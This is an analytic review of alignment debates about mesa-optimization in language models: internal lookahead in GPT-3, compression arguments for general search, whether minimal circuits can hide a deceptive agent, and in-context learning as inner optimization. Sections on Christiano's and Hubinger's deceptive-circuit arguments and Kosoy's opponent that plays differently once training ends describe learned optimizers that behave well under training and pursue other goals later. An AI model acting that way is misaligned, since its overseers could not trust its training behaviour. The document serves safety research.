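Krueger, who posted as capybaralet at the time, objected before reading the post that beam search shouldn't help even in principle. Since GPT-3 never trains on its own output, it should simply match the true probability of each token given the tokens before it. That probability already takes every possible future into account:

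p(word | text) = Σ p(word, continuation | text)

The sum runs over all the ways the text could continue after the word. One commenter's example is the choice between "a" and "an". Suppose 18 per cent of texts that begin "For breakfast she ate" continue with "an egg", 12 per cent with "an apple" and 5 per cent with "an" and something else. The right probability for "an" is then 35 per cent. A network could calculate this by listing the foods and adding up their probabilities, or it could have learned the figure directly. If it has already learned the right figure, listing the foods won't improve its prediction.

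Krueger based this on conservation of expected evidence, the rule that your present belief must equal the average of the beliefs you expect to hold after seeing more evidence. A network that simulates how a text might continue hasn't received any new evidence. Lookahead could even make a perfect predictor worse. If the plain network's figures in the table were exactly right, the equal mix would raise the average loss by about 0.06 nats, assuming it left the proportions within "anything else" unchanged.

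Maxwell replied that a perfect predictor "would not be improved by lookahead or anything else". The post was about what training might favour while the predictor was imperfect, and with the technology of the time it would still be imperfect when training ended. If the lookahead column gave the true frequencies, the same equal mix would lower the average loss by about 0.19 nats.

Krueger had already granted in the same comment that estimating the right probability efficiently, in one forward pass, might sometimes involve approximations to beam search. Maxwell replied that this was exactly the possibility the post explored, so the two mostly agreed. Krueger's objection shows that lookahead can help a predictor only by making its probabilities more accurate, but it doesn't settle how a network arrives at accurate probabilities.

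Krueger's formula also implies, though neither of them pointed it out, that a search which kept every continuation and weighted each by its probability under the plain network would not change the predictions, however bad the network is. The probabilities of everything that could follow a given word add up to 1, so the continuations of "orange" would have a total weight of 0.30 × 1 and those of "marigold" 0.02 × 1, which are the plain network's original figures. Beam search changes the figures only because it discards most continuations. "Marigold" gains because a few good lines hold much of its probability, while the probability of "orange" is spread thinly over many poor ones.

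Beam search improves next-word prediction only if authors tend to avoid words that are hard to continue from and the network without search doesn't already account for this. That is plausible for a poem that has to rhyme, or for a chess problem, where a search can follow a line of play to its end and check whether Black has won. Most prose has no comparable test at the end of a sentence.

### A predictor with a search attached

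nostalgebraist took up Krueger's point and added a different objection. An optimal predictor will have the benefits of lookahead "priced in", and someone might say that it prices them in by looking ahead internally. But that pictures a predictor that is good in other respects and hasn't priced in lookahead, with a search running on top of it. nostalgebraist saw no reason why the computation would divide up in this way, when the benefits of lookahead were small and beam search would take a lot of parameters to implement. (nostalgebraist thought the benefits small because a forecast of a text, like a forecast of the weather, soon goes wrong.)

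This is a better objection than Krueger's, and Maxwell's reply about imperfect predictors doesn't answer it, because an imperfect network can improve its plain predictions instead of adding a search. The amplified version has two separate parts only because Maxwell described it that way. In a real network all the weights train together, and the more the plain part learns about rhyme, the less a search can add. The plain part can easily learn to avoid "orange", "month" and "silver" at the ends of lines. The objection is weaker for new and difficult chess problems, where there is no easy substitute for calculation, but those are rare.

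Another commenter argued that training rewards lookahead in nearly all text, because writing most sentences requires some idea of where they are going. The commenter thought GPT-3 was more likely to do this using concepts that span many words, such as the overall cadence of a sentence or an idiomatic phrase it is in the middle of, than using beam search. Maxwell classed these concepts as learned heuristics, which are less worrying because a network can't easily reuse them to plan in an unexpected domain. When Steve Byrnes asked whether weighing several directions for a text in parallel would count as mesa-optimization, Maxwell doubted that the term was all-or-nothing.

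Someone also asked why gradient descent would find lookahead just because it improves performance, when gradient descent never finds most of the many programs that would improve a network's predictions. Maxwell answered that whether gradient descent finds lookahead probably depends on complicated details of the loss surface, and that "hoping and praying" it won't is not a robust approach to safety. The questioner accepted that even a small chance of catastrophe was too much, but still wanted to know how likely it was.

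Maxwell had argued in the post that training pushes networks towards lookahead, and in the reply argued only that nobody could rule it out. This weaker claim may well justify precautions, but it gives no reason to expect lookahead in any particular network.

Maxwell suggested that a network might develop lookahead during a period of training when it lowered the loss, and that the lookahead might later become useful for other things. This is possible, but gradient descent doesn't preserve a mechanism that has stopped being useful, so the other uses would have to emerge before further updates repurposed those weights.

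Maxwell expected that GPT-4 would either still be unable to plan satisfying endings for the stories GPT-3 couldn't finish, or develop some internal lookahead general enough to reuse across many writing tasks, but didn't know how likely each outcome was. Another possibility, based on nostalgebraist's objection, is that a larger network learns a lot about how stories end and writes better endings without a general search.

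Maxwell's post also proposed testing this by building the amplified version out of GPT-2, trying different weights for the average, and checking whether it gives real text a higher probability than plain GPT-2 does. GPT-2 was a better choice than GPT-3, which might already be looking ahead. If the amplified version did better, lookahead could improve GPT-2's predictions, though training might produce the same improvement some other way. If it did no better, that could mean either that lookahead doesn't help predict the next word or that GPT-2 already had its benefits.

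### Why beam search writes badly

OpenAI didn't seem to offer beam search as an option in GPT-3's interface, which is odd if lookahead is so useful. Maxwell's post suggested that OpenAI might have tried beam search and found that it added nothing because GPT-3 already looked ahead internally.

The post also gave some less exciting explanations. Beam search tends to make language models repeat themselves. In one example, a model given the start of a passage about walking a cute dog generates the same statement twice in a row, that the narrator may never be able to walk the dog again. Maxwell also cited work by Ari Holtzman and colleagues, who found that people don't write by stringing together high-probability words, and readers want to be surprised now and then.

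Commenters disagreed about how widely beam search failed. One said it had never worked for networks trained to maximise likelihood, going back to small character-by-character models in 2015. Another pointed out that it had helped early translation systems. Someone replied that translation systems still used it, because translating a sentence is a short task with something close to a right answer, and that the problems appear in long, open-ended writing.

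Too much search can make output worse even on closed tasks. Cohen and Beck (2019), in *Empirical Analysis of Beam Search Performance Degradation in Neural Sequence Models*, studied three tasks and found that wider beams favoured sequences with a very improbable word near the start and more probable words after it, and that these sequences tended to score worse on quality. "Marigold" followed by an easy rhyme is this kind of sequence. It happens to be right in Maxwell's poem, but a search that favours this pattern will also pick many first words that are wrong.

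Some of the repetition comes from searching for the most probable text. Suppose a coin lands heads 60 per cent of the time. The single most probable sequence of 100 tosses is 100 heads, which is about 11 million times as probable as any particular sequence of 60 heads and 40 tails. But 100 tosses will almost certainly include some tails, because so many more sequences contain a mixture. A perfect model of this coin would still produce only heads under beam search, so repetitive output doesn't by itself show that training went wrong.

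Training may contribute as well. *The Difficulties of Text Generation using Autoregressive Language Models* describes the problem of exposure bias: a model trains on human text but generates from its own previous output, and its errors compound. The same overview discusses unlikelihood training, a remedy for repetition that adds a penalty for giving probability to tokens the text has already used:

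extra loss = −k Σ log(1 − p(c | text))

Here the sum runs over the tokens c already used, and k sets the size of the penalty. According to the overview, the penalty works in practice, but there is no good theoretical reason why less repetition should make a model match human text better.

The dull prose that beam search produces hardly matters to Maxwell's argument about training, since, as Maxwell noted, beam search could still improve next-word predictions. Its failure is also not good evidence that GPT-3 was already looking ahead, because beam search failed on the small models of 2015 too, and internal planning is a far-fetched explanation for those failures.

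But two of the causes are relevant. Maxwell's post granted that if human text regularly surprises the reader, searching for predictable continuations may not help a model predict it. Exposure bias would also affect a search inside the network, because the search would base each imagined word on earlier imagined ones.

### Maxwell's remedies

Maxwell's simplest proposal was to change the training task to one like BERT's. BERT, a language model from Google, learns to fill in hidden words using the text on both sides of the gap. If "marigold" is hidden, the network can infer from the rest of the poem that the word has to rhyme with "old", so it has much less reason to look ahead. Maxwell thought some incentive would remain, for example in predicting the hidden moves of strong chess players. It was unclear how well such a model could write, although Maxwell hoped that its ability to revise would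 help. In one of Maxwell's examples, a model designing an aircraft could revise the engine after describing the wings, which a model that only writes forwards can't do.

The more ambitious proposal was to keep next-word training but skip the updates that reward lookahead. Before each update, the programmers would compute the amplified version's prediction, and they would skip the update if that prediction gave the actual next word a higher probability than the plain network did. In the table's example, the amplified version gives the actual next word 6 per cent and the plain network gives it 2 per cent, so the network would learn nothing from the cheese poem.

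In that example, the rule blocks a harmless lesson about rhyme along with any lesson about search, because it depends only on probabilities. Maxwell expected training to take longer, and suggested variants that would balance the updates towards and away from the amplified version instead of skipping them. Penalising agreement with the amplified version was riskier, because a network might learn to run the search internally to avoid the amplified version's answers.

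The main objection is that beam search is only one way to look ahead. The commenter with experience of language models argued that any objective that rewards better predictions will reward some kind of lookahead, so if training blocks the kind that resembles beam search, the network will learn another kind. Maxwell had anticipated this in the post and proposed training a separate program to find whatever form of lookahead helped most, then blocking that form. He called this version underspecified. He also conceded in the post that a network might search without looking ahead. For instance, to predict the description of a newly discovered animal, it might use an optimization algorithm to work out what the animal is like.

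Krueger thought stopping mesa-optimization completely "seems mad hard" and preferred to manage a system's incentives, for example by training it on a fixed dataset so that it would have less opportunity to learn about its physical surroundings. Maxwell answered that partly stopping mesa-optimization would still be useful, and that managing incentives wasn't enough because training is partly random and might produce the wrong kind of optimizer anyway.

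Testing any of these remedies required a network that was known to search. Maxwell and the commenter agreed that someone should try to build one on purpose. Maxwell suggested using the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest route through a set of cities. Researchers could pick cases where always going to the nearest city gives a route very different from the best one, train a small GPT to predict the best route city by city, and check whether the remedies made any difference.

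## The argument that compression favours general search

The lookahead that Maxwell described would be a narrow tool for checking how the next few words might go. "Risks from Learned Optimization" had already given a reason to expect something broader, based on an argument that isn't specific to text. A network that faces many different problems can learn a separate rule for each, or it can learn one procedure that works out an answer to each one. If training favours short solutions and the problems are varied enough, it should produce the single procedure.

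Hubinger and colleagues illustrate this with a maze. Suppose the way out passes 10,000 forks with two branches each. Listing the correct turns takes 10,000 bits, where a bit is one yes-or-no choice, but a program that can solve any maze might take only 2,000. Training that strongly favoured short programs could produce a general maze-solver even if it used only one maze. Compression doesn't always favour search, though. A few simple rules are enough to play tic-tac-toe perfectly, and compression is unlikely to help a network that has to classify random noise.

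### When one search is shorter than many rules

Suppose a network has to handle N tasks. Separate rules cost h bits each. A search procedure costs S bits once, plus g bits per task to specify the goal. The search is shorter when

S + N·g < N·h, or N > S / (h − g)

The argument assumes that describing a goal takes fewer bits than storing a rule. Suppose each rule takes 1,000 bits (h), each goal takes 100 (g), and the search procedure takes 90,000 (S). At 100 tasks, storing rules and using search both take 100,000 bits, and search takes fewer for any larger number of tasks. At 1,000 tasks, the rules take a million bits, while the search procedure and its goals take 190,000.

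The formula also assumes that the rules have nothing in common, which overstates their total length. Suppose a shared library of 30,000 bits shortens each rule from 1,000 bits to 200. Search is then the shorter option only above 600 tasks. So a long list of tasks isn't enough to make search the shorter option. The rules for those tasks must also be hard to shorten through kinds of sharing that take fewer bits than search.

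Hubinger and colleagues' own toy model deals with effort instead of storage. They measure optimization in bits, each of which halves the set of options still in play. Training has P bits to spend. It can spend f(x) of them on building a network that does x bits of searching for itself, and it spreads the rest over N kinds of situation, each of which needs a completely different policy. Each situation then gets a total of

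(P − f(x)) / N + x

bits, and training picks the x that makes this largest. Take P = 10,000 and, for illustration, f(x) = x². With 20 kinds of situation the best x is 10, and search raises the total only from 500 bits to 505. With 200 kinds the best x is 100, and search doubles the total from 50 to 100.

"Risks from Learned Optimization" acknowledges that its model makes many questionable assumptions. For language, the most doubtful assumption is that each situation needs a completely different policy. Recipes and legal briefs share grammar, spelling and much of their vocabulary, so what a network learns from one also helps with the other.

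### Whether the smallest circuit can contain a harmful optimizer

A short program can take a very long time to run. Hubinger and colleagues expected that penalising running time would favour stored heuristics, and they speculatively conjectured that the smallest boolean circuit that solves a problem can't be a mesa-optimizer. A boolean circuit is a fixed arrangement of simple gates such as AND, OR and NOT. It has no loops, so a step that a program would repeat 1,000 times needs 1,000 copies of its gates. Counting gates therefore penalises long computations as well as complicated ones. The conjecture matters for language models partly because a forward pass of GPT-3 has no loops either.

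Paul Christiano posed a version of the question in 2018. He imagined a circuit containing an agent that predicts well only because it has realised that good predictors survive. In other conditions, the agent might give predictions that serve its own goals. Christiano suspected that the smallest circuit for the task couldn't contain such an agent, because the agent uses gates to decide whether to predict well, and a smaller circuit could predict well without them.

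In *Are minimal circuits deceptive?* (2019), Hubinger argued that this hope fails under two assumptions. The first is that for some set of tasks, such as classifying images from labelled examples, the smallest circuit that handles them all learns a model from the examples and then runs it. The second is that the learned model is harmful on at least one of these tasks. If the tasks are combined into one, the smallest circuit for the combined task is the same learning circuit, so it also produces a harmful model on some inputs. This can happen because selecting for a small circuit doesn't make that circuit select for small models.

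The proof's conclusion depends mostly on its assumptions. One commenter noted that the proof never uses the claim that the circuit searches, and that it would work for any property in place of deception. Another doubted that the smallest circuit would learn at all. People train networks to recognise images because they can't write a program to do it directly, but such a program would be faster, and the smallest circuit would presumably be that program.

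Hubinger answered that storing solutions takes more resources with every new problem, whereas a learning algorithm should take a constant amount of time for each. For example, it seems hard to beat gradient descent at finding the lowest point of an arbitrary bowl-shaped function. The commenter agreed that a table of answers would do worse than learning in that case, but still expected very good heuristics to do better. So Hubinger showed that small circuits are not guaranteed to be safe if those assumptions hold, but did not show that the assumptions hold.

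Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematical theory of alignment, proposed a counterexample in which the harm comes from what the circuit predicts, not from the demand for a small circuit. Suppose we train a circuit to predict an opponent's moves and use its predictions to beat the opponent. The opponent knows that the later games will differ from the training games, so during training it plays as an agent that looks for a strategy whose best reply has the strongest possible counter-reply. The smallest circuit that predicts those moves contains the same agent, so we win the training games and lose the later ones.

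### When a small circuit runs a search and when it stores the answers

Kosoy's example led to a short exchange with Abram Demski in August 2020, under Demski's post "Mesa-Search vs Mesa-Control". Demski distinguished systems that compare options from systems that steer towards a goal without comparing options, as a thermostat does, and had put Kosoy's example in the second group. Kosoy objected that the circuit simulates an agent, and that if the agent searches, so does the circuit. Demski had been assuming that a smallest circuit would never search and would do something closer to memorising the output of a search.

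Kosoy replied that a circuit simulating a machine that runs for t steps needs a size at most proportional to t². That is much closer to the search's running time than to the size of a table storing all its answers. Demski then estimated when the circuit and the table would be about the same size. A table covering every possible input of n bits needs 2ⁿ entries, so the two are roughly tied if the search also takes exponential time, and the circuit is smaller only if the search is faster than that.

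How the search compares in size with the table depends heavily on the bound. With 20-bit inputs, the table has 1,048,576 entries. By Kosoy's formula, a search of 1,000 steps needs up to a million gates, ignoring constants, which makes it almost the same size as the table. But Kosoy's bound is loose. *Improved Bounds on the Space Complexity of Circuit Evaluation* (2025) uses the tighter result that a circuit of size O(t log t) is enough. The search then needs about 10,000 gates, a hundredth of the table's size, and the table is smaller only if the search takes more than 65,536 steps.

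Even when a search is smaller than a table, the smallest circuit might not run a search, because both figures are only upper limits on its size and some formula or heuristic might be smaller than either. Also, a table needs entries only for the inputs that occur. If only 5,000 of the million possible inputs occur, a table of 5,000 answers could be smaller than the 10,000-gate search. A circuit could also combine the two, as chess programs do when they look up solved endgames and search all other positions.

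### Wentworth's case for general-purpose search

Many people who doubted that training would select for search had in mind a wasteful method that LessWrong writers call "babble and prune", which generates complete plans, discards the bad ones and repeats. In *What's General-Purpose Search, And Why Might We Expect To See It* (August 2022), the alignment researcher John Wentworth answered that neither people nor good algorithms search like this. He defined a general-purpose search as a process that takes any problem or goal from a fairly broad range and returns a plan that solves the problem or scores well on the goal.

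One of Wentworth's examples is planning a trip to the grocery store. There are a dozen stores around but free time is scarce, so the shopper first finds a gap in the calendar, then picks a store near whatever comes before or after it. The shopper then remembers that frozen food has to go straight home and moves the trip to the end of the day. The shopper uses each constraint to rule out a large group of plans at once, and never compares complete plans.

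Wentworth called such a search retargetable, because giving it a different goal makes it solve a different problem. This lets it call itself on subproblems. To find a route from Los Angeles to Seattle, it can search for a route from Los Angeles to Sacramento and another from Sacramento to Seattle. Splitting the problem this way can save a lot of work. If the route has four legs between fixed cities and each leg has ten possible roads, there are 10,000 complete routes, but the search only has to check 40 roads if the choice on one leg doesn't affect the others.

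Search also needs heuristics to tell it where to look, and heuristics seem specialised. Closeness to the destination is useful for planning a drive and useless for moderating an online debate. Wentworth had two answers. One is that there are general ways to produce heuristics, of which the best understood is relaxing a problem:

1. Start with a problem that has many constraints.
2. Ignore most of them.
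3. Solve the easier problem that remains.
4. Use that solution to guide the search for a solution to the original problem.

In a maze, for instance, the constraints are the walls. Without them, the shortest way out would be a straight line, so the searcher should first try passages that end closer to the exit, measured in a straight line. A\*, a standard path-finding algorithm, uses estimates like this to decide which partial routes to extend.

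Wentworth's other answer was that heuristics usually depend more on the environment than on the goal. For someone with very little free time, "find a gap in the calendar first" works for meetings, holidays and workouts as well as for shopping. One set of heuristics can therefore serve many goals. A search can also store the solutions to recurring subproblems.

Wentworth then returned to the 2019 argument. Training favours compact solutions, and if the training problems vary widely, it should favour a few general pieces over many specialised ones, provided the network's design can express the general ones. Recursion adds a reason to expect a search that accepts any goal instead of one with a fixed goal built in. Every subproblem counts towards N in the formula. With the earlier figures, two tasks that each break down into 60 different subproblems would take N past 100.

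Wentworth concluded that a system might quickly become much more capable once it acquired general search, especially if it had already learned many general heuristics. He also concluded that researchers might be able to align a system by finding its search process and giving it a different goal.

In the comments, Leon Lang asked whether the options still have to come from somewhere. A shopper who looks up nearby stores doesn't try them one by one, but the computer that answers the query has to go through a database. Wentworth replied that trying options is fine once the problem is small, but fails on large problems because only a tiny fraction of the possible plans work. Most of the effort therefore goes into breaking the problem into smaller ones.

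This reply deals fairly well with Ivan Vendrov's worry, raised in a post two days earlier, that internal search would take too much computation to be worthwhile. Vendrov wrote that Wentworth's post had made him think search resembling A\* was substantially more likely. But Wentworth's evidence that such a search is possible comes from human planning and from algorithms that people wrote. Whether training would find one depends on whether training favours compact solutions.

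### From short programs to gradient descent

The training loss doesn't penalise long programs, so a preference for short ones must have another source. One possible source is the network's limited size. Hubinger and colleagues expected training to get as much performance as possible from whatever capacity a network has. A network that stores its chess knowledge compactly has more capacity left for everything else, and using that capacity well lowers the loss.

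Wentworth relied on a different mechanism. When a solution needs fewer parameters, more settings of the remaining ones leave its behaviour unchanged. If a network has ten weights that can each take 100 values, a solution that fixes three of them can occur in 100⁷ ways, and one that fixes six can occur in 100⁴ ways, so a random draw would hit the more compact solution a million times as often.

There is some evidence that training behaves a little like such a draw. Quintin Pope cites an experiment in which researchers drew random networks until they found one that fitted the training data. The networks found this way also did well on new data, and their predictions on it correlated strongly with those of networks trained by gradient descent. This supports a general bias towards simple functions, but it doesn't show that a search is among them.

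Vendrov wasn't convinced by the step from compactness to volume. If it were right, Vendrov argued, engineers should be able to compress a model like GPT-3 to a tenth or a hundredth as many parameters. In practice they managed roughly a factor of two before performance dropped sharply. Lucius Bushnaq answered that a region with half of all directions free would already be very large. The free directions might also be combinations of many parameters, in which case deleting individual parameters wouldn't remove them. Bushnaq's reply seems right to me as far as it goes, though it makes the theory harder to test.

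Vendrov also proposed a different explanation of why large networks generalise. Weight decay, a common addition to training, penalises the sum of the squared weights, which isn't the same as penalising a long description. Suppose a computation needs weights that add up to 4. A single weight of 4 has a square of 16, while sixteen weights of 0.25 have squares that add up to 1. Weight decay therefore favours the sixteen weights, although a single weight is easier to describe. Bushnaq thought the pressures towards small squared weights and short descriptions might still be roughly equivalent, because networks with fewer independent features have broader regions of low loss. Vendrov said this would be a crux if true.

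Gradient descent moves in small steps, so it can reach a compact search algorithm only if each stage along the way lowers the loss, or at least doesn't raise it much. Hubinger and colleagues warned that a large part of a search algorithm might have to be in place before it improved performance at all. A list of rules handles more cases with each rule added, but a half-built maze-solver may be no better than none.

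### Pope's hypothesis about general circuits

In *Hypothesis: gradient descent prefers general circuits*, Pope (2022) suggested how training might reach general solutions in small steps. A circuit is a part of a neural network that does a particular job. Each training example pushes the network towards circuits that predict it well. A circuit that helps with 1,000 examples gets a push from all of them, while a circuit that stores one answer gets a push from only one example and tends to decay while the network trains on the others. Training should therefore gradually merge narrow circuits into broader ones.

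Pope used this to explain grokking, in which a network first memorises its training data and only much later learns to handle new cases. In the original experiments, small networks learned operations such as x × y (mod p), the remainder when the product is divided by p. Pope suggested that, between these two stages, a network might learn rules that each work for only some inputs. If p is 97, ordinary multiplication gives the right answer whenever the product is below 97, as with 8 × 9 = 72. For products from 97 to 193, the network only has to subtract 97. Several such partial rules could then merge into one that always works.

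In one experiment, accuracy on new cases rose from about step 30,000 until it levelled off at about step 800,000, which fits a gradual process. But Pope ran no experiments that tested the mechanism itself. Thirteen days later, in *Favorite / most obscure research on understanding DNNs?* (2022), Hebbar asked readers for little-known work on neural networks. Pope recommended the post but said it might not be correct.

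The alignment researcher Rohin Shah preferred a different account of grokking, in which the network finds the general solution by chance and then quickly becomes confident in it. Shah expected a much higher learning rate to speed up this last phase. Experiments by Tom Lieberum and Pope gave mixed results, which Shah counted against that account. Shah noted that language models don't seem to grok, but thought that most networks probably combine shallow circuits into more general ones. That makes Pope's mechanism more plausible for language models than grokking, its main evidence, would suggest.

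Mircea, Sadrtdinov and colleagues, in *Shared Gradient Discovery and Superposition*, later studied a similar idea in language models. They proposed that examples which push the weights in the same direction lead to shared solutions that generalise, and found that this could explain how circuits emerge. *The Low-Hanging Fruit Prior and sloped valleys in the loss landscape* predicts instead that training is more likely to end up with combinations of shallow circuits, because once a network has a reasonable solution, improving it is easier than replacing it, even if the replacement would be simpler. For example, a network with decent chess heuristics would keep refining them and never develop search.

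Even if training favours general circuits, those circuits need not perform search. For example, the general solution to modular multiplication calculates the answer without comparing candidates. The central hypothesis of *Deep learning as program synthesis* is that deep learning succeeds by looking for simple algorithms built from reusable parts. Training would then be a search, but the algorithms it finds might not perform search themselves.

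### From varied problems to text

Wentworth's argument applies to systems that meet a wide variety of problems, as GPT-3 does in its training text. Thane Ruthenis added that the world often puts agents in situations they couldn't have memorised a response to, and that where failure is fatal, this creates direct pressure towards generality. Ruthenis saw something similar in machine learning, where training often doesn't repeat examples. Text prediction also presents new problems, but a language model that can't solve one only has a very slightly higher average loss, whereas an animal that can't solve one may die.

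Goals also take more bits to specify when the task is predicting text. For example, a network that predicts a beginner's chess moves by searching needs to encode the beginner's search depth and blind spots as well as the goal of winning. If these details raise g from 100 bits to 900, the search in the earlier example becomes shorter only above 900 tasks, and if they raise g to 1,000, it is never shorter.

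Recursion is also harder to exploit in a transformer. Vendrov pointed out that recursion favours search only in recurrent networks. GPT-3 applies the same weights at every position in the text, so one copy of a search could work on many positions at once. But its layers don't share weights, so a search needs another copy in a later layer to call itself or to look further ahead. With five copies, S in the example rises from 90,000 bits to 450,000, and the break-even point rises from 100 tasks to 500.

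A network that is large enough and trains on enough text could still contain a general search, since the number of tasks could be far above any of these thresholds. But the argument lacks a reason to think that search is the shortest way to predict text in particular. Daniel Murfet, who studies the mathematics of learning, asked in the comments on Wentworth's post whether some general statistical principle makes general-purpose search come to dominate when a system learns from sequences of varying length, but nobody in the thread offered one.

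## Whether learning from the prompt is a form of inner optimization

GPT-3 could already learn in context, an ability that looked like a general procedure. Gwern wrote in *The Scaling Hypothesis* that the model had "learned how to follow directions and learn new tasks from a few examples". Researchers disagreed about whether such a learner inside the network would count as a mesa-optimizer.

### Agents that kept improving with frozen weights

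The argument began with reinforcement learning. Adam Scholl's post of 12 August 2020 described experiments that Matthew Botvinick, a neuroscientist at the AI company DeepMind, had discussed in an interview. Botvinick and colleagues had trained recurrent networks on bandit problems, in which a player has to find the best of several slot machines with unknown payout rates without wasting too many turns on the others. Each training episode used new machines. The researchers then froze the weights and gave the network machines it had never played. It still tried them out before settling on the one that paid best.

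Since the weights were fixed, whatever the network learned about the new machines had to be in its activations, the numbers its layers compute from the input. A recurrent network carries some activations forward from one step to the next. For a bandit problem, it is enough to carry two running counts per machine, its tries and its payouts. If a machine has paid out on 7 of 10 tries, and all payout rates were equally likely beforehand, the best estimate of its rate is (7 + 1)/(10 + 2), or about 0.67.

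Some readers took this as evidence that mesa-optimizers arise easily, because one learning algorithm had produced a network that behaved like another learning algorithm. In "Mesa-Search vs Mesa-Control", Demski admitted that it sounded a bit absurd for training to build a second reinforcement learning algorithm inside the network when the programmers had already written one. Demski suggested that rewards might be so rare that an inner learner with its own, faster feedback would help, or that the outer algorithm might adjust too slowly.

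Hubinger added a simpler reason in the comments. Training can't learn from an action until the agent has taken it and received the reward, so if choosing good actions requires learning, the network has to do some of that learning itself. One commenter objected that the programmers could update the weights after every step. But weight updates are poorly suited to keeping count because, as another comment pointed out, gradient descent changes the weights in small local steps, whereas a network can set its activations to the right counts directly.

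An inner learner can also be much more specialised than the outer algorithm that trained it. A commenter gave the example of Dactyl, a robot hand whose network adapts to changes in the hand within a few tries. The commenter guessed that the network did this several orders of magnitude faster than the outer algorithm could have, but the network would be useless at Dota 2, which the same outer algorithm could learn.

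Gwern remarked that GPT-3 showed the same kind of learning with frozen weights. This led Demski to ask why people treated such learning as a sign of inner optimization in a game-playing agent but not in a text predictor. Demski thought it was partly because text prediction sounds harmless, while reinforcement learning sounds like the pursuit of goals. Demski called this reason "completely spurious" and saw nothing that would make the inner learner more agent-like in one case than in the other.

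### The rainy-day example

Demski's post also gave a reason to think that none of this learning was optimization. In a world that is usually sunny, but where rainy days always come in pairs, a predictor will learn to expect a second rainy day after the first, and nobody would call that an inner learner.

If rainy spells vary in length, so that rain today makes rain tomorrow more likely, one rainy day in the input improves the predictor's forecast for the next day. This already looks a little like learning from one example. If longer spells are also more likely to continue, the forecast keeps improving as the predictor sees more rain. The rules could also drift, so that rain and sun alternate for a while, then come in long spells, then repeat a pattern such as rain, rain, sun. A predictor that handles all of this has to work out from recent days which rules currently apply.

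A calculation shows how a fixed rule can do this. Suppose there are two equally likely climates. In the steady one, each day repeats the previous day's weather with probability 0.9, and in the changeable one with probability 0.1. After a single rainy day, the probability of rain tomorrow is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1, or 0.5. A second rainy day raises the probability of the steady climate to 0.9, and the forecast of rain to 0.82. After a third, the forecast is 0.89. The predictor applies the same formula every time to a different input.

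Demski concluded that such a system "just has a very good model", with no further agent inside it, but added that with enough variety, one general way of adapting may become easier to learn than every particular adaptation, and that this might count as mesa-optimization. This is the compression argument applied to ways of adapting instead of rules, and it has the same gap, because a general way of adapting need not compare candidates. For example, the formula for the two climates would work for any number of climates, and it only multiplies and adds.

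### Finding a task or learning it

In a post called "GPT-3: a disappointing paper", nostalgebraist took an even more deflationary view. On this view, GPT-3 learned arithmetic in training, and it uses the sums in its prompt to recognize that more arithmetic comes next, not to learn how to do it.

Demski found this plausible for arithmetic but thought the boundary was very fuzzy. Writing a Harry Potter parody in an unfamiliar style, for example, relies on much that the network has already learned, and GPT-3 couldn't have learned the same task in an alien language. Yet the task is new, and the model can do it after a minimal demonstration. Demski wanted to reserve the term "mesa-learner" for a system with a general-purpose learning algorithm, rather than a very good conditional model, and wasn't sure where GPT-3 belonged. A commenter thought the difference was one of degree, like the difference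 between warm and hot water rather than between water and ice.

Two later experiments separate task location from learning better than the 2020 examples could. *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (Min, Lyu and colleagues, 2022) replaced the correct answers in a prompt's worked examples with random ones. Across 12 models, including GPT-3, accuracy usually fell by no more than about five percentage points. This is good evidence for task location, because random answers carry no information about which answer goes with which input. The models must have relied on the rest of the prompt, such as its format, its subject and the list of possible answers.

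In *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, Wei, Wei and colleagues (2023) gave models examples with the answers reversed, so that positive film reviews were labelled "negative" and negative ones "positive". Small models mostly ignored the reversal. The largest ones followed it, and their accuracy on the true labels fell below chance. A model that only used the examples to recognize a task it already knew, judging reviews, would not have done this. It might have recognized a different task, "judge the review and say the opposite", but the more unusual the rules a model can pick up, the less difference there is between recognizing a task and learning it.

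Demski expected systems to move further towards general learning as they grew, and so came to think that inner alignment problems, in which a trained system pursues something other than its training objective, would be frequent in practice. Demski had previously regarded such problems as a black swan, and still thought there was little evidence. The new view was also partly good news, because if the problem arose early, researchers might have time to develop countermeasures while the misaligned systems were still only moderately capable.

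### Hubinger's claim and Shah's reply

Hubinger went further than Demski. He commented that language modelling "ticks all of the boxes necessary to produce mesa-optimizers", and he had long thought so. *Conditions for Mesa-Optimization*, the part of the 2019 work on what makes a mesa-optimizer likely, considers properties of both the task and the training process. It gives tic-tac-toe as an example of an unsuitable task, and text prediction is about as different from tic-tac-toe as a task can be.

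A commenter asked for a task that requires learning within a single step, with no chance to store anything for the next. Hubinger offered language modelling, because to predict what a person will write next, the network has to learn from the prompt what the person is trying to do, "and then do that". The commenter accepted this and imagined giving a future GPT some new mathematical definitions and asking for original proofs, but added that a task can require learning in this everyday sense without requiring the network to contain a reinforcement learning algorithm.

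Hubinger's argument has the same weakness. Working out what the writer of a letter about a leaking kettle wants is inference, and the network can do it with the same kind of calculation as in the weather forecast. Language modelling may have the right properties to produce mesa-optimizers, but the need to learn from the prompt doesn't establish this.

Rohin Shah rejected the evidence from the bandit experiments altogether. An agent that plays the video game Pong looks at where the ball is before it moves the paddle, and nobody calls that a learning algorithm. Shah saw no difference between this and an agent that plays a bandit problem by looking at which machines have paid out before it picks one. He argued that the bandit agent is also just responding to its observations, and that people call its policy a learning algorithm because researchers have published "learning algorithms" for bandit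 problems. In his view, anyone who had thought about the best policy for the task would have predicted the result.

Shah then distinguished two meanings of the question of how likely mesa-optimization is. The first is how likely a network's weights are to encode a search algorithm, and Shah considered the bandit experiments "~zero evidence" on that question. The second is how likely a trained policy is to learn without gradient descent. Shah thought any intelligent system had to do this, since it should be able to learn quickly.

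Shah's point about evidence is hard to dispute, and the others mostly accepted it. Hubinger agreed, and said he had been making the same point when he said the network must learn because weight updates come too late. Demski replied that he had meant much the same thing in the post, where he had separately noted that an optimizer might steer towards a goal without searching. They still differed in emphasis, as Demski and Hubinger were impressed that adaptive behaviour arises so readily, while Shah thought this had never been in doubt and was not evidence about search.

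### Learning without a memory

Unlike GPT-3, the bandit networks had a memory, which seemed important to some. Botvinick and colleagues had listed recurrence as one of three conditions for an inner learner to emerge. A recurrent network that has played a slot machine ten times can keep a tally of the results in its hidden state. GPT-3 has no such state and predicts each token from the text in its context window.

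Demski answered that GPT-3's lack of recurrence hardly matters if it can achieve the same thing by reconstructing what it has learned at every step. A commenter argued more generally that a large enough network that can see the whole history can compute anything a hidden state contains, because a hidden state is a summary of that history, usually one that leaves things out. Neither a GPT that could see only one token at a time nor a recurrent network without its hidden state could learn from its prompt.

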